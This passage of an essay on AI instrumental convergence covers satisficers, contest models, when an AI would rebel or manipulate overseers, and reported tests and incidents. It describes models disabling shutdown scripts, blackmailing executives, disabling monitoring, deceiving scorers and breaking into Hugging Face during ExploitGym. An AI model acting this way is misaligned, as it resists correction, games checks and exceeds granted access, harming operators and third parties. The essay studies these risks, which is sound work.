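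A deadline is another way to limit over-verification. Gallow's example was an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. According to the forum post, the agent might convert the Earth into computers after delivering the milk, to confirm that it had. Delivering the milk within the next ten minutes should be a safer goal, because after ten minutes the agent can no longer change whether it succeeded. More checking would then be useless, since information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision (Bostrom 2012). But by Bostrom's reasoning, the agent can't be completely certain that the ten minutes are over, since its clock might be wrong. If the agent places no value on saving resources, that doubt is enough reason to keep using them. A deadline therefore seems to need a small penalty for using resources too.

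### Settling for good enough

Besides changing the agent's goal, as the remedies so far do, designers could change how it chooses a plan. A maximiser looks for the best plan, while a satisficer stops looking once it finds one that is good enough, such as a plan with a 95 percent chance of producing a million paperclips. Building one factory would probably meet that standard, but so would converting the solar system into factories and computers, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the single factory. Bostrom points out that if the agent thinks of the extreme plan first, it will accept that plan.

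*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers a different difficulty, that a machine aiming for 95 percent certainty could never be fully certain that it had reached 95 percent. This is a problem only if the machine tries to maximise its chance of having reached the threshold. A thermostat turns off the heating when it reads 20 degrees, without checking that the reading is correct. A satisficer can likewise stop when its estimate reaches 95 percent.

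Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that the easiest way to reach its target is to become a maximiser. One reader gave the example of Sally, a game show contestant who is content with any plan that gives her nine paperclips on average. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips, and if she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and receive ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for ten and expect an average of nine.

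The example depends on Sally's target being an average. Another reader noted that such an agent would be content with one chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips, since that averages ten. If every paperclip after the ninth were instead worth nothing to her, ten would be no better than nine, and she would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied to this kind of proposal that such an agent is already a maximiser, but with a limit on how much it can value. If so, the over-verification problem comes back, because Sally can always become a little more certain that she has nine.

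Armstrong's argument doesn't apply to every satisficer. If an ordinary plan already reaches the target, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, but the rule doesn't forbid it either, because it gives no way to choose among plans that are all good enough. Designers could add a requirement to choose the plan that uses the fewest resources. This would rule out converting the solar system, but the plan that uses the least of the agent's own resources might be to steal a million paperclips from someone else. Another reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that a satisficer might build a machine to gather resources for it, and that the machine might keep running after the satisficer had reached its target. A limit on only the agent's own use of resources wouldn't cover the machine.

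*New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a design by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from the best few percent instead of always picking the best one. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic and the agent picks from the best 1 percent, its chance of picking a catastrophic plan is at most one in 10,000. This method gives up some performance, and it is only as safe as the ordinary plans it starts from.

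*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme on agents that aim for a target. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number, and has no reason to raise the expected value beyond that. But if the target is an expected million paperclips, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion also meets it, so the target alone doesn't rule out reckless plans.

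### Whether trained agents behave like this

Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that calculates expected utility and pursues it without limit. Developers train AI agents instead of writing out their goals, and a trained agent may not work that way. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that AI agents have goals and optimise them, an assumption that may not be obviously true.

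Some trained agents have gathered far more than they needed. Thorstad discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and then caused deforestation in new environments. Both seem to have carried over behaviour that had worked in training, though from the outside they look as if they want unlimited resources. Neither was trying to become more certain of meeting a bounded goal. Thorstad stresses that many such examples involve very simple systems.

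He thinks a language model trained on text from nearly every field is much less likely to make this sort of mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it rejected the idea as inefficient, because the points came from the chests. This suggests the model can recognise a pointless surplus when someone describes one, but, as with its answer about tumours, it might act differently during a long task.

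*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers the possibility that an AI will have some unintended wants that people could meet with few resources. It suggests that developers may do well to meet these wants, mainly when the AI largely wants to help and can't yet overpower them. This might reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. A satisfied AI might try less hard, though the author thinks developers could test for this and plausibly correct it with a little training. In some circumstances, the AI might also turn to more ambitious goals that its developers don't share, much like the agent with ten bounded goals and one open-ended one. The author doesn't expect the approach to work indefinitely, because there is still a high risk that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity will take control, even if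 their wants take few resources to meet.

These experiments and proposals don't establish whether capable trained agents behave like unlimited maximisers. Researchers could test this more directly by giving an agent a task with a clear end and far more resources than it needs, then recording how much it uses after the task is almost certainly complete. They would also have to vary what the agent loses by using more. If an agent keeps checking its work when it has no other use for the spare resources, it might stop once checking carries even a slight penalty, or it might continue because it learned in training that people reward thoroughness.

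## What opposition from people and rivals adds to the cost

An agent with a modest goal may still need a lot of resources if people are trying to switch it off, because they can respond to each precaution it takes. If the agent copies its files to a second data centre, they can look for the copy. The agent then has to hide it better, and they have to search harder. How much protection is worthwhile therefore depends on how these people will respond to it, which the agent would not have to predict if the danger were fixed.

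### Two sides and one prize

Economists often model such struggles as a contest. Two sides want a prize worth V, and each decides how much to spend on winning it. A side that spends x against an opponent's y wins with probability x/(x + y), and neither side gets its spending back. The first side's expected gain is therefore

Vx/(x + y) − x,

which is highest when x = √(Vy) − y.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units. If the opponent always spent 1 unit, the agent would do best to spend 9, for a 90 percent chance of winning. These figures are almost the same as for an agent with 100 units that faces a fixed threat of 1. But an opponent that sees the agent spend 9 units does best to spend 21. The agent's best response to 21 is about 25, and the best response to 25 is also 25, so both sides settle there. Each spends V/4, a quarter of the prize, and has an even chance of winning. The agent now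 spends nearly three times as much as it would against the fixed threat, and it is much less safe.

Total spending rises with the number of rivals. When n equal sides compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². If the prize is worth 100 units, ten sides spend 9 units each, or 90 percent of the prize in total. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its average gain is 1 unit.

Two sides spend less on a contest when one is more effective than the other. Suppose each unit of the agent's effort does as much as *a* units of its opponent's, so the agent wins with probability ax/(ax + y), where x is the agent's effort and y is the opponent's. If winning is worth V to each side, both do best to spend the same amount, aV/(1 + a)², which is largest when the sides are equally effective (*a* = 1).

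| Agent's advantage *a* | Each side spends | Agent's chance of winning | Agent's expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 75% | 56.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99% | 98.0 |

Sub-goals that people or rivals oppose therefore take the most resources when the two sides are nearly equal, and few when the agent is far ahead. The agent can do even better if it moves first and its opponent can see what it has spent. With an advantage of 100, the agent need only spend a single unit to ensure that any resistance would take more resources than it could be expected to gain, so the opponent spends nothing.

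Resistance also takes few resources when an agent is far behind. The weaker side in the last row uses about 1 unit too, because more effort would barely improve its 1 percent chance. So if an agent uses almost nothing to resist people, that alone doesn't show whether it is far weaker or far stronger than they are.

These results assume that both sides value the prize equally. If people value keeping control at 10,000 units and an equally capable agent values escaping it at 100, people spend about 98 units and the agent about 1, and the agent nearly always loses. The results also give spending as a fraction of the prize, which may be a small part of what the agent has. An agent with 10,000 units that competes with an equally matched rival for a prize of 100 spends 0.25 percent of its resources.

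### Trade, concession and waiting

If two equals split the prize without fighting, each gets 50 units, twice the 25 it would expect from a fight. Either would be better off accepting even 30 than fighting. But an agent with a hundredfold advantage expects 98 units from fighting, so it has no reason to settle for less.

An agent can bargain for its own survival. People have little reason to switch off a system that earns more than its electricity costs, so ordinary useful work may protect it better than any defence. Hall and Waser expected AI systems to cooperate for broadly similar reasons. A weak agent can also make concessions, such as accepting monitoring or giving up a project that alarms people, and may lose less that way than it would in a struggle.

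Waiting can be better than either. If an agent is equal to its opponents now but expects a tenfold advantage next year, its expected gain from fighting rises from 25 to about 83. It should not wait if its opponents are improving faster than it is, or if they plan to replace it within the year.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less dangerous in these systems than analyses of very powerful AI suggest, because such a system is less likely to win and so also has less motive to fight instead of cooperating. In his view, the most important factor is how the value the system expects from cooperation compares with the values of successful and failed aggression.

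If those three values are C, S and F, the system gains by rebelling only when its chance of success is above (C − F)/(S − F). Shulman suggests two ways to raise that threshold if people can't make AI robustly safe. They could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, or credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as good for the system as successful aggression.

For example, suppose people offer a system 1 percent of the world's resources in return for cooperation, and a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should rebel once its chance of success is above 1 percent. If its goal needs only a thousandth of the world's resources, the offer already gives it all it wants, and it should not rebel however likely it is to succeed. But this holds only if it trusts people to keep providing the resources.

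The prospect of shutdown makes cooperation less attractive to an AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI whose objective differs from human values, and derives the conditions under which it gains more by confronting people than by complying. Those conditions depend partly on how likely people are to shut the AI down and how much it values later rewards.

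A simple calculation shows how these two quantities interact. An agent gets 1 unit in every period it operates. It can comply and face some chance of permanent shutdown in each period, or attempt one rebellion that either frees it forever or ends it.

| Discount rate | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of complying | Value of being free | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
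| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.2 | 100 | 9% |

The patient agent in the last row would attempt a rebellion even with a small chance of success, because it expects to lose nearly everything anyway. This makes it harder to stay safe by shutting systems down often, since frequent shutdowns leave an agent less time to prepare a rebellion but also less to lose by attempting one.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad human-level abilities or better, might not always avoid costly conflicts. It defines a conflict as costly if some other outcome, such as a peaceful settlement, would have been better for every agent involved. It also argues that a conflict that is costly for people might not be costly for the AI systems. In the contest model, for example,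 an agent with a hundredfold advantage loses only about 2 percent of the prize by fighting for it.

One obstacle to a settlement is that people may not be able to trust an agent's promise to behave. Once they have given the agent what it wants, it may do better by breaking its word, and people who realise this won't make the deal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that AI may change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves and predict one another. It also warns that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as agents become more capable.

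### Changing a goal to stay in operation

An agent that can modify itself might make its promises believable by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably know that. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change.

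In an example with made-up numbers, an AI could make 100 paperclips if its programmers left it running, but there is a 90 percent chance that they won't. If it keeps its goal, it can expect to make 10. If it changes its goal to devote half its resources to the programmers' wishes, and they leave it running, it will make 50. The AI would therefore serve its original goal better by making this change.

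This agent gives up half its resources to stay in operation, but uses none of them on locks, backups or weapons. An observer who counted only resources used for defense would put the share for self-preservation at zero. To stay in operation, the agent also gives up keeping its final goals unchanged, which Bostrom listed as a convergent sub-goal alongside self-preservation.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases of this kind. The agent must expect that adopting the new goal would serve its old one better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goal at least partly. The last condition seems the hardest for a trained system to meet, because its developers never wrote its goal down. The agent would do best if it could convince people that it had changed without really changing, so they would want evidence that is hard to fake.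 In the story, the AI later uses considerable computing power to search itself for hidden code that might restore its old goal.

How much of its goal an agent gives up depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal unchanged. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. Among many equally advanced agents that barely survive, each could keep gaining slight advantages by giving up a little more of its original goal, until hardly any of it was left. Similarly, the ten equal sides in the contest spend nearly the whole prize on trying to win it. Miller and colleagues say the agents might agree to limit the competition, but each would worry that the others were cheating.

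### A helper the AI could not control

An agent might try to become strong enough to ignore people instead of bargaining with them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an economic model to examine when a paperclip-making AI would do this. The model starts from what Gans, an economist, calls a jungle economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1, while the AI starts with no strength and no resources. Building more strength takes more resources, but using it takes none.

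The AI keeps getting stronger as long as each step brings in more resources than it uses. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people own 100 units, spread evenly from the weakest person (strength 0) to the strongest (strength 1), and that reaching strength *s* requires 40*s*² units. Every step brings in more than it uses, so the AI uses 40 units to become the strongest and takes all 100. If reaching strength *s* requires 100*s*² units instead, the AI stops at strength 0.5. It uses 25 units, takes 50 from the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone.

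Each step also has to use resources the AI has already taken, and since it starts with none, it must get its first resources without spending any. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine it doing this by persuading people or trading services.

The model supports the usual fear until Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and it can become more powerful only by creating one that specialises in gathering power. This helper would be stronger than its maker and would seek resources for itself, so it would take the maker's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI never switches the helper on, because the helper would threaten it in the same way that it threatens people.

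The paperclip AI creates AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, because it can withhold resources from them and they would share its reason for not building an AI that gathers power. It gets all its resources through voluntary trade because it has no power to seize anything. Gans concludes that the AI can't make people worse off.

He considers whether a superintelligent AI could design a helper that hands over what it gathers and then stops. He doubts it, because the helper could never be certain that its maker had enough power, much as Bostrom's paperclip AI keeps recounting its paperclips because it can't be certain of the total. He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI could improve itself without creating a separate agent. If it could do so while keeping its original goal, his reassuring result would no longer hold. Ngo's trust in copies of himself also counts against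 that result, since an AI that trusted its helper as much might well build it.

Gans assumes that using power consumes no resources. This suits an agent far stronger than its opponents, but not one facing opponents nearly as strong as itself. If fighting used up 30 of every 100 units the AI seized, then in the example where it would have taken everything, it would stop at a strength of 0.875, and the strongest eighth of humanity would keep its resources. Gans also rules out coalitions, but an AI stronger than any one person might still be weaker than everyone combined.

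The AI would still refuse to build a helper if fighting used up a moderate amount of resources, because the AI has no strength of its own and so its resources are the easiest for the helper to take. But if fighting used up so much that the helper would leave the AI alone, the AI would have less to fear and might build it. Gans's conclusion therefore depends on the helper being a separate agent with different interests that can overpower the AI without using up many of its own resources.

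### Human override as a cost

People can obstruct an agent just by keeping the ability to stop it or change its instructions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this ability as an obstacle to almost any goal that takes time and doesn't itself depend on human welfare. Suppose an agent would produce 100 units of whatever it values if nobody intervened. If there is a 10 percent chance that people override it, and an override loses it 80 units, its expected loss is 8 units. The agent would therefore prefer a lower chance of override, whatever it is producing.

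Clark compares four responses. The agent can comply and accept the expected loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people who decide whether to intervene, or remove them. Compared with complying, each response is worth

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the response works, Δ is what the agent recovers if it does, c is what the attempt uses up, and p is the chance that the attempt provokes an override. If that happens, the agent loses d′ instead of the d it already expected to lose. If the response is to remove people, the agent also loses what they supply, such as electricity and maintenance, so Δ is d minus the value of those supplies.

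Clark declines to estimate these quantities, so the figures below are invented. They assume that people's supplies are worth 30 units to the agent.

| Response | q | Δ | c | p | d′ − d | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Become indispensable | 60% | 4 | 1 | 1% | 72 | +0.7 |
| Influence overseers | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 5% | 72 | −2.1 |
| Remove people | 50% | −22 | 5 | 50% | 92 | −62 |

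The agent does best by making itself indispensable, though this gains it less than 1 percent of its output. No response could recover more than the 8 units it expects to lose, so it should never use more than 8 of its 100 units on avoiding override. Even if removing people were free and certain to work, it would leave the agent 22 units worse off, because it would lose what they supply. If they supplied nothing it needed, the agent would gain 8 units instead. People's protection therefore weakens as AI systems become less dependent on human work, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

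Clark points out that employees and companies face similar choices about the people they answer to. They often lobby those people or become hard to replace, but they almost never remove them.

An agent that valued human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but Clark argues that it might still manipulate its overseers because there are so few of them. If 20,000 people oversee an AI that serves 8.1 billion, they make up about 2.5 millionths of the population. An agent that simply adds up everyone's welfare would therefore lose at most about that fraction of its total by manipulating all of them, even if it counted their loss of independent judgment as severely as possible. Clark acknowledges that the argument fails if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright, or if it counts having overseers who aren't manipulated as part of everyone's welfare. The loss would also be larger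 if the agent had to manipulate the wider public to reach the overseers.

The main objection concerns agents that are unsure of their goals. Clark discusses the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about what it should do. Suppose the agent thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the person knows which. The agent expects 0 if it goes ahead regardless and 5 if it lets the person stop the plan when it is bad, so it has reason to keep the off switch working. An agent that is certain of its goal can also benefit from oversight if people catch its mistakes.

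Clark accepts this and limits the argument to agents that expect no benefit from correction. Clark conjectures that most agents will expect none, partly because current training doesn't give a system explicit uncertainty about its own objective. But that is a weak reason to think an agent would see no value in having its mistakes caught. As Clark notes, people constantly correct a system's errors when developers train it on human feedback.

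Clark also concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The comparison of responses covers only one round of decisions. An agent might first make people less watchful or less necessary and remove them later, when the figures in the last row of the table would be quite different.

### The effort of hiding an aim

With the figures in the table, influencing overseers would be worthwhile if the chance of provoking an override were below about 2 percent. An agent that can hide its actions therefore has more options, but hiding them takes effort. Miller and colleagues note that an agent's actions may reveal its goals even if nobody can read its code. The agent could mislead observers by acting against its own interests, but it would lose something each time.

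Hiding an aim may also take extra reasoning. Besides doing its assigned task, a system that conceals what it wants has to work out what its overseers expect, keep its behaviour consistent with that, and judge when it can safely stop pretending. Developers often want systems that solve problems with less computing, and rewarding this in training might favour systems that do less of this extra reasoning. A system with nothing to hide doesn't need to do any of it.

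The extra reasoning may be too small for this to work reliably. Once an agent has concluded that it should behave well until it has a safe opportunity, it doesn't need to repeat the whole argument during every task. If a task takes 10,000 steps of reasoning and concealment adds ten, the difference is 0.1 percent, which could easily be lost in the ordinary variation in how the system solves problems. A steady pressure of that size might still add up over a long training run. But training for efficiency could also shorten the reasoning without removing the aim, leaving a system that conceals the aim out of habit in almost no extra steps.

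## What experiments and incidents show about AI agents' effort

Researchers have repeatedly put language models in situations where they could resist shutdown, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test. The agents in these cases are language models that can run commands, send messages and use other software over many steps. Nearly all the published figures are rates, meaning the fraction of runs in which an agent resisted shutdown or took access that nobody had given it. This rate can be very different from the share of its steps, computing or money that the agent used to do so, or the share of task performance it gave up.

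### A 90 percent rate and a 1 percent share

Suppose three agents each do the same task 100 times, and every run takes 400 steps.

| Agent | Runs in which it resists shutdown | Steps it uses to resist in each of those runs | Share of all its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 0.9% |
| B | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| C | 90 | 200 | 45% |

Agents A and C resist equally often, but C uses fifty times as many steps on resistance. B resists much less often than A but puts more of its effort into resistance. A may resist often only because resisting is easy. If one small change to a file prevents the shutdown, an agent with even a slight reason to continue may make that change nearly every time, but the same agent might never make it if it took 300 steps.

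### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In the first round, in May 2025, a model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that, without instructions to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. With such instructions, it still rewrote or disabled the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown.

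Thorstad describes a larger version with thirteen models, in which a model counted as resisting if it answered further problems after the warning. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

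Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90 percent even under strengthened instructions. The two accounts may refer to different wordings, and Thorstad's is more useful because it gives a rate for each wording.

Palisade Research later ran a similar test with a robot dog, described in its *Technical Report*. A language model controlled the dog using images from its camera and was told to patrol a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

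In the maths test, resisting shutdown takes the agent very little effort and lets it finish the task. Suppose there are ten problems, the shutdown comes after the fifth, and disabling the script takes a tenth of the effort of solving one problem. An agent that complies solves five problems, while one that resists solves all ten and uses about 1 percent of its total effort on the script. The test can therefore show how often agents resist when it takes little effort and lets them solve more problems, but not whether they would still resist if they had to give up one problem, or six, to do so.

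### Blackmail and sabotage

In other tests, resisting takes little effort but harms someone. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and several other models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, and most of them engaged in blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this behaviour less common but did not stop it. Chin notes that Anthropic had not seen it in real use.

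A blackmail email takes a few hundred words, so it too uses only a tiny share of the model's effort. The model gives up the executive's privacy and its own honesty, if it cares about such things. This is closer to Thorstad's bank robbery than to a trade-off between protection and work. But each scenario offers the model one kind of harm at one level of severity, so the results don't show how much harm it would accept before it stopped.

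The blackmail rate also depends heavily on training. In a follow-up in May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. Chin reports that the rate in Anthropic's test fell from 65 to 19 percent, and that more recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic also found four other problems in tests of agents working independently: secretly tampering with code, helping with fraud, altering transcripts and encouraging a user to share private information. Chin concludes that the same underlying motive will lead to other harmful behavior after developers train away the blackmail. The four problems are weak evidence for a shared motive, because none is obviously an attempt to stay in operation, though Chin could still be right.

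Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The researchers gave it a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. According to Chin, the model tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of tests, and to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 percent. Without the strongly worded goal, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 percent, which suggests that some of the behaviour came from how forcefully the researchers told the model to pursue its goal. Apollo described these as tests of what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

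### Unclear instructions, stories or survival

A model in Palisade's maths test is told to solve the problems and warned that it is about to be shut down. It may resist because it doesn't know whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown matters more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by changing the instructions. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, including in o3 and o4-mini. When they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the task, the models complied every time.

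The second result is good evidence that these models don't value staying in operation for its own sake, because a model that did would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the last problem as before it. But the result doesn't rule out self-preservation as an instrumental sub-goal. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would have no reason to keep running afterwards, like Russell's coffee robot once it has delivered the coffee.

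The first result is harder to reconcile with a model that cares only about finishing the task, because such a model would lose as many problems by shutting down under the clearer instruction as under the vague one. The tested model's compliance with the clearer instruction suggests that it also gives weight to what people ask of it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out self-preservation, but they think the behavior in the test has too many other possible causes to be compelling evidence of it.

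Palisade's follow-up somewhat supports the survival explanation. According to Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown*, models were more likely to resist when told that they would "never run again" if they shut down. This is puzzling if the models care only about the maths problems, since a permanent shutdown leaves the same number unsolved as a temporary one. Yet Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in the DeepMind tests when the researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. That shutdown would also be permanent, but the researchers gave a reason for it, which may have led the models to treat it as a legitimate request rather than an obstacle.

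Role-play is another possibility. An essay on the website Human Progress argues that language models are very good at continuing a story, and that Anthropic's emails consistently pointed toward blackmail. Besides the affair and the five o'clock deadline, they included messages from colleagues who mourned the AI's shutdown as if it were a friend's execution. On this view, a model in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. The essay still treats this as a reason to keep such models away from people's emails and bank accounts, because a role-played threat can do as much damage as a sincere one.

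The models' written reasoning partly tests the role-play explanation. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded it was in a test. One might expect the opposite if the model were only playing a part. But the model may have learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test, and a model playing a part might also write that the story is real. So the finding weakens the role-play explanation but does not refute it.

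The Human Progress essay also argues that designers can avoid the problem by giving systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and always yield to further instructions. The results for GPT-5 and o3 suggest that even a line in the instructions often works. Grok 4's results show that this approach may not be reliable, though Thorstad points out that the model was one of thirteen.

Some models resist shutdowns that don't threaten them. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback) describes an April 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI agent. The models defied direct instructions in order to protect it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models may use deception to do this. A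 model gains no extra running time by saving another, so behaviour that looks like self-preservation can have other causes. The model might be acting out a story about loyalty, or it might have learned to help agents it works alongside.

Palisade has suggested a cause that doesn't require a survival motive either. Developers often reward models mainly for correct final answers when training them on maths and coding. A model can therefore learn to get round whatever stands between it and the answer, which would include a shutdown script. This explanation fits the maths test well, and it also fits what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

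### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent had to attack a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared service, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

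The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The participation rate depends on which agents one counts. The 700 attackers were about 58 percent of the agents that used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 3.5 percent took part.

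Most of the agents that sought help had a task they couldn't do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the targets. They did not simply submit the flags, because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

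METR used AI agents to look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
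| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Still, nothing on the list resembles a wish to stay in operation, and the agents mainly aimed to get a passing score. The login details and computing access they gathered are a much better example of resource acquisition, since agents could use them for many purposes beyond the original one.

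According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the scorer the agents were trying to deceive did not exist. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the campaign of deception did their score more harm than good. It resembles the endless recounting by Bostrom's paperclip AI, but that AI is trying to remove a tiny remaining doubt, while these agents thought they would probably fail, which made a large effort more reasonable.

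### Dividing effort between the task and the sub-goals

The incident left far better records than any laboratory test, which might make it possible to calculate what share of their effort the agents put into sub-goals. METR estimates that about 60 percent of the board's messages and files related to Hugging Face at the height of the attack. Of the messages METR could sort by content, only about 5 percent were mainly for coordination, while roughly half shared information or ideas.

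These are shares of messages, and messages were a very small part of the work. The agents sent about 63,000 messages, not counting files, or roughly 50 each. If an average message took 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to write, an agent that produced 3 million tokens used less than 0.2 percent of them on messages. The work that the agents reported in those messages could have taken nearly all the rest.

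Sorting every step in the transcripts by its purpose would be a better method, but METR published no such breakdown, and OpenAI withheld some figures on how much computing power the agents had. Sorting the steps would also be unreliable at present, because most transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while.

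Even perfect records would not settle what the task was. If the agent's goal was to exploit its target through the intended flaw, then the message board, the search for login details and the attack were all diversions. If its goal was to get a passing score by any means, nearly all of this activity served the goal. An agent that spent a tenth of its steps on the intended attack and the rest on deceiving the scorer would have a diversion share of 90 percent on the first reading and close to zero on the second. The chess agent's nightly copy of its files raises the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

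OpenAI favours the second reading, attributing the incident largely to reward hacking, along with impossible tasks and its models' persistence. While the model mainly responsible was being trained, agents sometimes earned rewards by probing parts of their environment they weren't supposed to touch, and they did so more often as training went on. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task. This is roughly what the resource balance principle predicts. An agent has little reason to look elsewhere while direct attempts at the task seem promising, but once they stop helping, looking for a useful shortcut is a better use of the next step, even if the chance of finding one is slim. The share of effort that goes to sub-goals would then depend on how hard the task is, and a measurement from one task would be a poor guide to another.

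How often agents attack infrastructure also depends on the setting. OpenAI later tested this during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

### Agents that risked their own runs

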